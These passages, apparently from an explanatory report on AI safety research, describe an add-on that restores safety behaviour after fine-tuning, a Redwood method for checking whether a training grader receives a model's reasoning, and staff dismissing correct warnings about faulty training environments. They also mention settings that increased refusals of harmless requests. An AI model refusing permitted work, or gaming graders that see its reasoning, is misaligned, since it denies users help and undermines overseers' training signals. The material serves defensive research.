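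Another way to limit the damage is to repair a model after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi identified a pattern in the original model's activations associated with safe behaviour, and turned it into a small add-on that strengthens this pattern in derived models without retraining. The Llama models gained about 8.5 points on safety, more than they had lost. With the Qwen models, settings that improved safety tended to increase refusals of harmless requests or reduce general ability. The researchers do not claim that the add-on would withstand a determined attacker, and a deployer has to know about the problem to install it.

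Automatic misuse detection transfers best to conditions that apply within a single company. Misuse detectors for apps have to infer the purpose of unfamiliar code, but an AI developer owns its training software and can test it directly. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a random sample of episodes and checking whether the score changes. If it changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader is receiving the reasoning. OpenAI's scan shows that a company can search its past training runs for this mistake, and Anthropic's search for open connections shows that a first scan can miss cases.

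Detection also requires people to act on the warnings, and developers of Apache projects often declined to. Similarly, Anthropic's staff dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.
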